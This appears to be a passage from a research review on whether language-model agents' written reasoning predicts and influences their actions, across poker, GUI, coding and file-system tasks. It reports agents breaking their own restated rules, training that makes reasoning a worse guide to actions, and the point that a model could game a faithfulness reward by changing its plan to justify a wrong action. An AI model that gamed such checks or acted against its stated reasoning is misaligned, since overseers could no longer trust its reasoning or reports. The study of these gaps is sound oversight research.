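Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, wrote rules to find stated moves in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b as it navigated a small grid with a key and a locked door. Its only moves were up, down, left and right. Those words often appear in reasoning about a grid without stating a move, so the rules skip descriptions ("to the left of the door"), idioms ("pick up the key") and negated moves ("cannot go up").

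With these rules and a model that labelled each sentence's function, they searched the text for a clear commitment, meaning a concluding sentence that names the move the agent went on to make, with no later sentence naming a different one. They found one in 753 of 1,276 decisions, or 59%. This search can't detect mismatches, because it starts from the move the agent made. If the agent had announced "left" and gone right, the decision would have counted as having no commitment.

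The other 41% may still have been predictable. Okcu and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at many points and made the same model choose a move immediately. At the last of these points, its choice matched the agent's actual move in all 1,276 decisions. By then the move was settled for the agent's own model, even where the program found no clear announcement. This result does not establish whether a different model could have predicted the move from the text.

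### What the decision line leaves untested

The decision line comes immediately before the action, so the agent only has to repeat a word it has just written. The rates of 0.7% to 1.8% show that models do this reliably, but not how well anyone could predict an action from ordinary reasoning, which often has no decision line.

The line also leaves out the size of a bet. A raise of 20 chips and a raise of the agent's entire stack of 10,000 both match `DECISION: raise`. Comparing only tool names similarly ignores the arguments of a call, so it would accept a move that sends a folder to the trash.

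This study used only a pattern-matching program to read what the agents wrote. It did not test whether a language model could predict the move from the free reasoning, or measure how often a reader could guess the move from the cards and bets alone. It is therefore unknown how much reading the reasoning improves predictions. The improvement might be small, since an agent with a very weak hand facing a large bet will probably fold whatever it writes.

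The 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner covers only 1,261 of its 2,036 decisions, or 62%. The model's reasoning arrives in a separate field, so its answer contains little besides the labelled lines and the action. Even with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the model sometimes ended its turn before writing them, and Wang excluded those responses. Over all 2,036 decisions, the line was present and correct about 61% of the time. The excluded decisions may well be the harder ones.

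### When the decision departs from the reasoning

An agent can carry out its stated decision even when that decision contradicts the reasoning before it. To study this separately, the agent in the further runs with Haiku and DeepSeek had to write four labelled lines before its action: its equity, the pot odds, a rule and its decision. Equity is the agent's estimated chance of winning the hand. The pot odds are the cost of calling divided by what the pot would then contain, so paying 10 chips to stay in for a pot of 50 gives 10/60, or 0.167. Calling gains chips on average when the equity is higher than the pot odds.

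The agent had to restate a rule from its instructions: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In the hand quoted above, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. The threshold for raising was 0.217, so the rule required a raise, but Haiku wrote `DECISION: call` and then called.

In this hand, the action matches the stated decision. A reader that saw the decision line would correctly predict the call, but one that saw only the two numbers and the rule would wrongly predict a raise. A study that scored both departures from a stated decision and violations of a restated rule as the agent "not doing what it said" would combine two different failures. Haiku departed from its stated decision in 0.7% of cases, but broke its own restated rule in 218 of 1,928 readable decisions (11.3%). DeepSeek broke its restated rule 3.1%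 of the time.

In 217 of Haiku's 218 departures from the rule (99.5%), the agent was too cautious, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Few of these decisions were borderline, since the stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average. Wang argues that a model that only had trouble comparing numbers would err in both directions. That argument depends on how often the rule required something other than a raise, because any departure from a required raise counts as cautious.

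A second experiment supports the idea that hedging was partly responsible. When instructed to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, Haiku broke the rule in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%. Of the remaining errors, 96.4% were still cautious.

A one-sided error hurts prediction less than a random one, because a reader that had seen many of Haiku's hands could learn that a middling hand plus the phrase "marginal strength" usually means a call, whatever the rule requires. Breaking the rule also isn't necessarily bad poker. The rule ignores much of what matters in the game, and a cautious call against several opponents may be sensible.

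### The knowing-doing gap

Researchers call it a knowing-doing gap when a model works out the right thing to do and then does something else. Studies that measure this gap usually compare the action with a calculation, a judgement or an outcome, rather than with a choice the model announced.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma 2 27B on a bandit problem, a game in which each of several coloured buttons pays a random reward with an unknown average. They asked the model to follow a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), which scores every button and presses the one with the highest score:

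score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. The second term is larger for buttons the agent has rarely tried and infinite for untried ones, so the algorithm tries every button before it starts choosing the best ones more often.

The model played 64 games of 50 steps. Schmied and colleagues counted it as "knowing" at a step if the button it calculated to have the highest score really did have the highest score, which happened 87% of the time. They measured "doing" by which button it pressed. They report that when its calculation was correct, it pressed the optimal button only 21% of the time and the greedy one, meaning the best-scoring button among those it had already tried, 58% of the time.

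Their sample response shows why this isn't a mismatch rate. The model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It calculated a higher score for green than for blue, gave the untried buttons an infinite score, and wrote, "We'll explore these later". It then stated that green had the highest score and pressed green. By its own calculation, the model should have pressed an untried button, so the step illustrates the knowing-doing gap. But the model announced green before pressing it, so anyone who read the announcement would have predicted the action. The error came between the calculation and the choice, as in the poker hand.

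*PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test with three options on two models of about 7 billion parameters. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reasoned correctly at 13.7% of steps and chose the right option in 41.6% of those. A version trained to read scientific papers efficiently reasoned correctly at 16.5% of steps and chose the right option in 50.3% of those. Random choice would be right about 33% of the time, so even correct reasoning was a weak guide to what these small models did. The larger problem was that both models reasoned incorrectly at more than 80% of steps.

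#### Judging that a tool is needed

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether a model correctly judges that a task needs a tool with whether it then calls one. The measure is the share of cases with a correct judgement and a wrong action, minus the share with a wrong judgement and a correct action. On tasks that all required an external tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for an instruction-following version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons before answering.

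This is closer to comparing words with actions, and the contrast suggests that reasoning helps a model act on its own judgement. But a reader couldn't derive a specific call from "this task needs a tool", because it doesn't specify the tool or its arguments. Because the measure is a difference, a score near zero could also mean that the two kinds of error were equally common.

#### Diagnosing a problem and running out of stock

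In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models managed an importer's inventory for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port or a surge in demand, from noisy weekly reports. Every order had to include a written rationale. Among weeks in which the rationale correctly named a current problem, the knowing-doing rate is the share that ended with too little stock to meet demand. It ranged from 24% for Grok 4.5 to 34% for Claude Sonnet 5.

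Shortages are outcomes, and because sea freight took at least three weeks, a shortage could result from an order placed long before the model wrote its rationale. Deb and Krishnan also found that shortages were more common in weeks when a model had diagnosed a problem than in weeks when it had missed one (34% versus 19% for Claude Sonnet 5). Their explanation is that the most severe disruptions are the easiest to notice and the hardest to withstand.

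In the paper's longest example, the written plans match the orders. In week 16, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested, wrote that it would skip its sea order, and skipped it. In week 22, with no stock left and 104 units still in transit, it wrote that ordering more would add to "an already oversized pipeline", and it ordered nothing. The company had no stock at the end of each of four consecutive weeks, which cost it $660 to $823 a week. A reader could have predicted both costly decisions from the rationales, but comparing the rationales with the orders would have shown no mismatch.

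### Thoughts and actions in coding agents

Coding agents choose from a wider range of actions than poker players, and they don't usually announce each one in a fixed format. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied 120 runs by three agents that fix software bugs: RepairAgent, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover. Researchers read the 2,822 steps in these runs and labelled by hand whether each action logically followed from the thought before it.

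Labellers found misalignment between thought and action in 1.4% of RepairAgent's steps, 3.2% of OpenHands's and 3.7% of AutoCodeRover's. These rates are close to the poker results with the decision line, but they measure something different. The label "aligned" requires only that the action make sense given the thought. In one of the definitions, the thought "I need to inspect usages of function foo" aligns with a search for calls to `foo`. Opening a file that uses `foo` would presumably align with it too, and a reader that had predicted the search would then be wrong. The share of aligned steps, 96% to 99%, therefore doesn't estimate how accurately a reader could predict the next action. The labellers also judged each action after seeing it, which is easier than predicting it.

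In one small misalignment, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix for a bug labelled Compress_13 and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix. The tool matched its thought, so only a comparison of the arguments would have caught the error. The error confused the agent, and a run that could have ended at step 6 continued to step 38.

Misalignment was more common in failed runs. In OpenHands, it affected 3.5% of steps in failed runs and 1.0% in successful ones. In AutoCodeRover, it affected 4.8% and 0%, although the successful runs contained only about 60 steps in total. At least one misalignment occurred in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and 1 of its 10 successful runs.

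Run length explains part of the difference in misalignment between RepairAgent's failed runs, which averaged 40 steps, and its successful runs, which averaged 22. At the successful runs' rate of 0.8% per step, a 40-step run would contain at least one misalignment 27% of the time, and a 22-step run 16%. The direction of causation is also unclear. A misaligned action can derail a run, as the empty fix did, but an agent already struggling with a hard bug may also be more likely to produce one. Bouzenia and Pradel still recommend that developers explicitly check whether actions match thoughts, though the check's usefulness depends on how many false alarms it raises.

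### How much tool calls vary between identical runs

An agent's action is easier to predict from the context alone if the agent would do the same thing again in the same situation. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, a common default that leaves some randomness in their output.

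Two scores, both from 0 to 1, measure how similar the runs were. Tool-sequence similarity counts the changes needed to turn one run's ordered list of tool names into the other's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Argument consistency compares the calls at the same step and divides the number of arguments they share by the number of distinct arguments across both. If two runs create the same calendar event with different titles but the other four arguments match, they share four of six distinct arguments, for a score of 0.67.

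On average, tool-sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The models mostly called the same tools in the same order, but their arguments varied more. Vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52. The argument score drops to zero at any step where two runs call different tools, so it partly measures tool choice.

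Much of the variation in arguments did no harm. Tasks on which a model's tool sequence was stable had a success rate of 90.2%, against 61.2% for less stable ones, while argument consistency had no significant relationship with success. Yagubyan's examples of this variation include differently worded searches and different date formats. A matching rule that requires identical arguments would count many of these differences as failed predictions. But an average relationship can't show that every difference is harmless, because a single email to the wrong recipient matters a great deal and would hardly change that relationship.

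The study also found that when two runs diverged, they began to do so within the first two steps 60% of the time. This is less striking given that even the hard tasks averaged only about three tool calls.

#### A ceiling for context-only prediction

This variation limits any reader that sees only the context, however capable it is. Suppose the agent chooses among several possible calls with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The best strategy is always to predict the most likely call, and that prediction is right with probability p_max. Two independent runs make the same call with probability s = p₁² + p₂² + …, and it follows that

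s ≤ p_max ≤ √s

If two runs made exactly the same first call 69% of the time, the best possible accuracy for predicting that call from context alone would be between 69% and 83%. These figures are only an illustration, because Yagubyan measured overlap between arguments, not exact agreement. At later steps, the maximum accuracy is higher than a comparison of whole runs suggests, because a reader can see what the agent has done so far. Two runs that differ at step three may do so only because they diverged at step one.

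Ten runs per task are also too few to show that a model is reliable on any one task. If an agent makes the same choice ten times out of ten, the 95% lower bound on its true rate is only about 74%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) presents the design of a larger experiment, with 20,400 trials of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four coding tools. It measures how often an agent loads a relevant skill, which is a file of instructions that the agent chooses by name and description. Before the main trials, each skill must pass 60 identical runs without a miss in one of the setups, which puts the lower bound just above 95%. Lee and colleagues note that the earlier results on tool calls don't establish how repeatable the choice to load a skill is.

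An agent's written reasoning could help a reader predict its next action more accurately than the context alone allows, because it may settle details that the context leaves open. For example, a request to summarise emails about the budget allows many search queries. If the agent first writes that it will search for "Q1 budget", the reader no longer has to guess. Reasoning can help most with the tool-call arguments that vary most between runs, provided the agent writes them down before it makes the call.

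## Reasoning about screens and the clicks that follow

Clicks are harder to predict than named tools because, as in the browser example, the reasoning names a target but the action is a pair of coordinates. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to add a transition to a slide, both with the comment "click the Slide Transition icon on the right". One clicks at (1888, 438) and the other at (1614, 489), and only one hits the icon. A reader that locates the icon correctly would report a mismatch for the click that missed, although the agent intended the same thing both times.

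Results on AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded tasks on Android phones, give a rough idea of how much a clear sentence helps. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with only the overall goal and then with a written instruction for each step. The instructions raised the share of correct actions from 78.0% to 94.8% for UI-TARS-7B-SFT, but only from 72.0% to 77.0% for GUI-Owl-7B. Some models can turn a clear description into the correct action most of the time, but an agent's own reasoning may be vaguer than these instructions, or wrong.

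### The execution gap and the reasoning gap

Dong and colleagues compared reasoning and actions in three families of phone agents: AgentCPM-GUI, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl. Their main results cover six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The steps came from three datasets: AITZ (4,724 steps), CAGUI (4,516 steps in Chinese apps) and AndroidControl (10,161 steps). Clicks made up 54% to 72% of the steps in each dataset.

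Two checks at each step used the reference action, which the dataset marks as correct. The first compared it with the action the agent executed, and the second with the action a reader model inferred from the agent's reasoning. Both the type of action and its details had to match, with some tolerance for clicks. In one example, a click about 50 pixels from the reference counted as correct. The table shows the four possible results, with the figures for GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI.

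| | Executed action is correct | Executed action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Implied action is correct** | Both right: 58.12% | Execution gap: 21.75% |
| **Implied action is wrong** | Reasoning gap: 2.88% | Both wrong: 17.25% |

The execution gap is the share of steps where the agent's reasoning implies the correct action but the agent does something else. The reasoning gap is the share where the agent acts correctly but its reasoning implies a different action.

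The reasoning scored higher than the actions in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The four exceptions were AgentCPM-GUI on AITZ and CAGUI, and two versions of UI-TARS on AITZ. Dong and colleagues conclude that agents often work out the right step and then fail to carry it out. Execution gaps ranged from 2.3% to 21.8%, and the three largest were all on CAGUI.

In a separate comparison of UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl, larger models had smaller gaps. Dong and colleagues report that the 72B models still had execution gaps above 10%. This doesn't fit their detailed results, which put the gap at about 9.2% for two 7B versions, when those should have larger gaps than the 72B models. The 10% may be the sum of both gaps, which is about 12% for the 7B versions.

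### Whether the reader relied on the reasoning

The model that interpreted the reasoning was AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the agents in the study, and it also received the screenshot. It may have taken the goal from the reasoning and worked out the next action from the screenshot, which would overstate how well the reasoning predicts the action.

This would matter most on CAGUI. When each model acted as the agent, AgentCPM-GUI chose the correct action on 91.2% of steps and GUI-Owl-7B on 61.0%. When AgentCPM-GUI read GUI-Owl-7B's reasoning, it chose the correct action on 79.9% of steps. Some of that improvement may come from AgentCPM-GUI's greater skill with Chinese apps, and each step it corrected that way would count as an execution gap. AgentCPM-GUI probably made some use of the reasoning, since its score would otherwise have been closer to 91%. Having it predict actions from the context alone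 would show how much the reasoning contributed.

The check against human judgement doesn't rule out this problem. The two experts labelled 1,800 steps, of which 1,431 were clear enough to keep. The reader agreed with the experts on about 86% of these overall, and on 77.4% to 93.8% depending on the model and dataset. For GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, the reader was wrong on 21% of the labelled steps, which is about the size of the execution gap it was measuring. The accuracy figures don't show whether those errors enlarged or reduced the gap. The experts also saw the correct click highlighted on the screenshot, which may have made vague reasoning seem to point there.

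AgentCPM-GUI also inferred actions from its own written reasoning. On at least 10.4% of CAGUI steps, the inferred action differed from the one it had executed as an agent. This could mean that the agent didn't follow its reasoning, but a different prompt or randomness in the original choice could also cause the mismatch. Gaps of a few percentage points in other agents are therefore hard to distinguish from errors in inferring the action.

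### When both actions are wrong

Even with a perfect reader, the two gaps would give only a lower bound on the mismatch rate. Each gap includes only steps where either the reasoning or the action is correct, so steps where both are wrong in different ways are left out.

In one case, an agent was asked to find the best-rated table lamp at Crate and Barrel. It wrote that it would close a pop-up offering a 10% discount, but the reference action was a click elsewhere, and the step counted as "both wrong". If the agent had written the same thing and then tapped the discount offer, its action would have contradicted its reasoning, but the step would still have counted as "both wrong". For GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, exactly one of the reasoning and the action was wrong on 24.6% of steps, and both were wrong on another 17.3%, so the mismatch rate could be anywhere from 24.6% to 41.9%.

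Qu and colleagues compared the action implied by an agent's reasoning with the action it executed. To determine the implied action, they had three larger screen models each predict the action 32 times from the same reasoning, took each model's most frequent prediction, and used the consensus among the three. For GUI-Owl-7B, the implied and executed actions differed on 2,493 of 10,000 steps (24.9%).

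Many of these may be reading errors. Qu and colleagues tested the method on 648 steps they had sorted by hand, half of them mismatches. It caught 95.4% of the mismatches but also flagged 15.7% of the steps where reasoning and action agreed. If the same error rates apply to the 10,000 steps, the true mismatch rate x satisfies

0.954x + 0.157(1 − x) = 0.249

which gives x ≈ 11.5%. More than half of the reported mismatches would then be false. This is only a rough correction, because the hand-picked steps may have been easier or harder to read than ordinary ones.

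The executed action was also correct far less often on mismatched steps (18.3%) than on the other steps (73.7%). But a reader that solves the task itself would produce the same pattern, since it would disagree with the agent mainly when the agent made a mistake.

An action that a benchmark marks as wrong may be valid. Zhang, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?*, examined 67 AndroidControl cases that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got right without reasoning and wrong with it. In 47.8% of them, the action marked wrong was a valid alternative. The model reasoned correctly and then gave an inconsistent response in only 8.9%.

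### Training actions to follow correct plans

When an agent takes a wrong action during reinforcement learning, training often penalises the whole response, even when the plan in it was correct. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that protects the correct plan from the penalty and trains the model to prefer the reference action after the same reasoning.

To find suitable steps, a rule-based parser searches the last four sentences of the reasoning, starting from the end, for one explicit next action. It rejects negated plans, plans with several steps and conflicting types of action. A planned click must include exactly one pair of coordinates, so "Click the confirm button" wouldn't qualify. A scroll must include exactly one direction, and typed text exactly one quoted string. Steps that the parser can't interpret stay in the ordinary training but don't receive the extra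 correction.

Cai and colleagues scored 8,444 AndroidControl steps with a different, looser program. It takes the last action written as a function call, or the last action word if there is none, and compares it with the executed action. It leaves out steps it can't score. The table also shows results on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in working phone apps.

| Training | AndroidWorld tasks solved | Agreement on judgeable steps | Agreement as a share of all 8,444 steps |
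|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 70 | 6,879 of 8,218 (83.71%) | 81.5% |
| With correction of every usable wrong action | 71 | 6,440 of 8,046 (80.04%) | 76.3% |
| PACT | 80 | 7,046 of 7,852 (89.74%) | 83.4% |

PACT raised agreement by 6 percentage points on the steps the program could judge. But the number of steps it couldn't judge grew from 226 to 592, and the share of all steps with confirmed agreement rose by only 2 points. The additional steps it couldn't judge could include many mismatches or very few.

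The measure is also a weak test of where clicks land. The program compares positions only when the reasoning gives coordinates, and it counts two positions as matching if they are within 14% of the screen's diagonal. On a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, that is about 370 pixels, or a third of the width. After ordinary training, only 19 of the 1,339 mismatches involved coordinates. The program also makes some of the same errors as the phrase parser in the poker study. For example, it can mistake a mention of an app's "Home" tab for a plan to press the phone's home button.

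The variant in the middle row corrected wrong actions without checking whether the plan was right. It solved one more task than the ordinarily trained model on AndroidWorld and one more on OSWorld, which has 369 desktop tasks. But agreement fell by 3.7 points, and by 7.9 points when the model also received an instruction for each step. One extra task could easily be chance, but the result shows that agreement can fall without a loss of task success.

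A model's reasoning can also match its click when both are wrong. In one case, a model was told to enable location access on a screen where the switch was already on. It misread the switch as off, planned to click it, and did so. A reader could have predicted the click from the reasoning, but the click would have turned location access off.

*PACT*'s main comparison is with outcome-based training, but another approach directly rewards agreement between reasoning and action. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes a score from −1 for a clear contradiction to 1 for agreement, which training converts into a reward between 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues object that a model could raise such a score by changing its plan to justify a wrong action.

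### Why the action differs from the reasoning

Qu and colleagues sorted 108 of GUI-Owl-7B's mismatches by what went wrong. In 66, the agent took a different type of action from the one its reasoning implied, such as scrolling instead of clicking. In 40, it took the right type of action on the wrong target, and in 2 the action was invalid. So most of these mismatches were not clicks that narrowly missed. The categories don't establish what caused a mismatch, and the cause can be harmless.

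#### Grounding errors

Grounding means finding the place on the screen that a description refers to. Choi and colleagues count a grounding error only when the agent names the correct target in its reasoning and chooses a suitable type of action, but the action misses the target. For GPT-5.4-mini, a language-model judge found such errors in 27.5% of the cases it labelled on OSWorld and 70.0% on WebForge, a set of web tasks. Choi and colleagues attribute the higher figure to web pages with many small targets. The judge labelled whole tasks of up to 50 steps, so the error rate per click would be much lower.

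Giving the agent full screenshots from earlier tasks raised the rate on OSWorld to 36.1%. Choi and colleagues suggest that irrelevant parts of these images distracted the model.

A grounding error doesn't suggest that the agent concealed its intention, but the resulting click can still do harm. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the model meant to press "VIEW RESULTS" but selected an unrelated size option. A reader that locates screen elements more accurately than the agent would report a mismatch, while one that made the same error would predict the agent's mistaken click and report nothing.

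#### Action formats

An agent may know what to do but express it in the wrong form, or in one the reader doesn't expect. Dong and colleagues give an example of a reasoning gap in which the agent wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner of the New York Times app, but then used the phone's own back command, which was the reference action. The two often have the same effect, so this gap may only reflect a strict matching rule.

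Scrolling has a similar problem, because a finger has to move up the screen to scroll a page down. In a sample from Qu and colleagues, GUI-Owl-7B wrote that it would scroll down for more hotels and correctly swiped up. A program that compared only the words "down" and "up" would wrongly report a mismatch. Cai and colleagues show a real mismatch, in which a model announced a downward swipe but swiped up.

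The way a model has to specify a location also affects its accuracy. In results from early 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash located 53.0% of screen elements when it gave a centre point on a standard scale, but only 14.9% when it had to give a box in pixels. Newer work has also found large differences. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had its highest error rate, 43%, when it gave coordinates.

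Some agents instead choose an element by its label or number in the data behind the screen. When the experimenters made that data conflict with the visible screen, the same model followed the data in 98% of cases when it acted by text label and in 11% when it gave coordinates. A reader with only the screenshot could understand the reasoning correctly and still predict the wrong target, so the reader needs access to the same data as the agent.

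#### Screens that change during reasoning

A click can match the agent's reasoning and still miss because the screen has changed. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to click a moving balloon. The agent chose the right position for its screenshot, but the balloon had moved by the time the click arrived, and the click missed by 84 pixels. A reader with the agent's screenshot would see that the click matched the reasoning, but a reader with a newer one would predict a different position and wrongly report a mismatch.

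Chen and Wang distinguish four timing failures:

- The relevant change disappears before the agent can observe it.
- The agent decides from an old screenshot although a newer one is available.
- The screen changes after the decision but before the click arrives.
- The click arrives after the deadline.

In a test with a balloon moving at 4 to 16 pixels per second, Qwen3.8-27B missed every time when it aimed at the balloon's original position. When the software moved the click to the balloon's latest position just before sending it, every click hit, with no change in response time. This update makes the executed coordinates differ from those the model chose, so a strict comparison of the two would flag a successfully corrected click as a mismatch.

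Running the model again was less reliable than using its original click. At 2 pixels per second, the original click succeeded in all 100 trials, while a new decision took so long that it failed in all 100. A reader that holds back each click to make its own prediction would also add delay, which could cause more clicks to fail.

Some systems edit the agent's record after it acts. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes one in which a second model examines the screenshots around an action and corrects the recorded thought and action when they don't fit what happened. This gives the agent a better history for its next decision, but anyone who measures mismatches from the edited record could miss the ones that were corrected.

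#### Learned shortcuts

Training on recorded actions may teach an agent to go straight from the screen to a familiar action, regardless of its written reasoning. Dong and colleagues suggest this is why AgentCPM-GUI's reasoning gap was larger than its execution gap on AITZ (9.4% against 3.5%) and CAGUI (8.1% against 2.3%). They also note that AITZ contains long and sometimes inconsistent reasoning, which could encourage a model to learn the actions and ignore the reasoning. The gaps are small enough that reading errors could also explain them.

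Cai and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They collected 23 first steps on which the ordinarily trained model wrote a correct plan for the current screen but then launched an app instead. On Pinterest, for example, it planned to tap a visible "+" button but issued a command to open the app. Launching an app is a natural way to begin a phone task, so the model may have done so out of habit. When they gave the model the same reasoning again and had it produce a new action, it chose the reference action in 13 of the 23 cases, while the model trained with PACT chose it in all 23.

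The training variants show how an agent could learn to act against its own reasoning. On AndroidControl, actions agreed with the reasoning 80.04% of the time when training corrected wrong actions regardless of the plan, and 86.43% when it corrected only actions that had departed from a correct plan. The first variant sometimes trained the model to take the right action after reasoning that pointed to a different one. This can improve individual actions while making the reasoning a worse guide to what the agent will do.

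## Experiments that replace the reasoning and watch the action

An agent's reasoning can match its actions at every step without influencing them, because the task and the screen may produce both. Experimenters test for influence by replacing the reasoning, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and having the model choose its action again. If the action changes when the reasoning does, the reasoning influenced it.

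Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran early tests of this kind on models that answered questions. They cut the reasoning short in one test and inserted mistakes into it in another, and checked whether the answer changed. *LIFT* (2025) gives the truncation test as a formula:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the question, a is the answer, and r₁ … rₙ are the reasoning steps. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after all the steps and 0.3 when the reasoning stops before step i, the score is log 3, or about 1.1 nats. A score near zero means that the answer was already about as probable before step i as it was after all the steps.

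### The file-lock task

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) applied such tests to agents in a small simulated file system, where a program can check every command. The file system contains three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log from `/logs` to `/archive`, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It gives one command per turn, for at most eight turns.

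The first message lists the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces which file, but not its new state. If `beta.log` starts out locked and the job flips it once, the agent has to work out that the file is now unlocked or spend a turn checking. All the messages stay in the prompt, so the agent always has the information it needs.

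Mouseli and Moayedi measured how often an agent's attempts to move or delete files in `/logs` involved locked files, which was against the rule. When Qwen3-8B gave its commands directly, 22.8% of its attempts broke the rule, compared with about 2% when it reasoned first. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning first lowered the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Qwen3-8B also completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so the agents didn't lower their rates by doing less.

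Most of the benefit came from reasoning written just before the command. Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 1.4% when all earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt and 1.9% when it was deleted. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped more in episodes twice as long, where the rate was 1.7% with it and 4.6% without it.

### Swapping the reasoning between two histories

These rates don't show that the agent used what it wrote, because reasoning also gives a model more computation before it acts. To test whether the content mattered, Mouseli and Moayedi made two copies of a saved prompt that differed only in whether one log file, such as `beta.log`, was initially locked. The file was still in `/logs`, and nothing later in the prompt mentioned its lock.

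The model first wrote reasoning for each copy. The experimenters then swapped the reasoning between the locked and unlocked copies and had the model produce only the command. It always gave its most probable command, so chance played no part. The table shows how often it moved the file.

| History in the prompt | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
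| File locked | File locked | 0 | 0 |
| File locked | File unlocked | 43 | 41 |
| File unlocked | File unlocked | 45 | 41 |
| File unlocked | File locked | at most 2 | at most 2 |

With the swapped reasoning, both models moved files that their own prompts listed as locked. Qwen3-8B did so in 43 of 114 pairs, compared with 45 when the file really was unlocked. In the rest of the unlocked cases, it chose a different command. The swap therefore reproduced nearly all of the effect that the reasoning could have. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history affected whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

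The history still had some influence. For Qwen3-8B, replacing the reasoning in the locked copy raised the average log-probability of the move from −29.3 to −13.6. Changing the history instead raised it only to −21.8, which was rarely enough to change the command. Okcu and colleagues also found that actions followed transplanted reasoning in their grid world.

#### When the lock has changed

Mouseli and Moayedi repeated the swap with files whose lock the background job had flipped once, so the agent had to work out the current state. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped-in reasoning. It moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs when given reasoning written for the unlocked copy, and in 4 pairs when given its own reasoning.

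The swap changed little for Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs with the swapped reasoning and in 7 with its own. This doesn't show that the model ignored its reasoning, because it moved the file in only 12 pairs even when the file was unlocked and the reasoning was its own. The two pieces of reasoning led to nearly the same behaviour, so swapping them could hardly make a difference. In a comparison set where no lock had changed, the same swap led Qwen3.5-9B to move the locked file in 155 of 303 pairs.

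### Filler text and correct state tables

In another experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and varied the text that came just before the command. The table shows how many attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. The rates are higher than in the full episodes, partly because the prompts all came from the third turn or later.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
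|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |
| The same number of tokens, all dots | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |

The dots didn't help, so extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit. Fluent reasoning about the wrong episode didn't lower the rate either.

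The state table result is more surprising, because the table gave the model every fact it needed but lowered the violation rate far less than the model's own reasoning did. The table also led Qwen3-8B to check locks 18 times instead of 155 and issue 148 move commands instead of 79, so it broke the rule more times in total than it did with no text.

In the full episodes without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete locked log files 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the prompt already described the file as locked and nothing had changed since, so tracking changes to the locks wasn't the model's main difficulty. Reasoning seems to have helped it apply the rule to facts it already had, as well as work out new ones.

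### The plan and the facts behind it

If correct facts don't ensure a safe command, changing the facts in finished reasoning may not change the command either. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by reversing only the reasoning's explicit statements about the file's lock, such as "beta.log is locked". Only one pair across both models showed a change in whether the agent moved the file.

One edit changed the reasoning to list `alpha.log` as unlocked, but the reasoning still ended with an instruction not to touch the file and a plan that concerned only the report. Qwen3.5-9B locked the report, as planned. The action therefore appears to follow the plan and conclusion, even when they no longer fit the facts stated earlier. Similarly, the poker agent in the earlier example called, as it had decided, although its own numbers required a raise.

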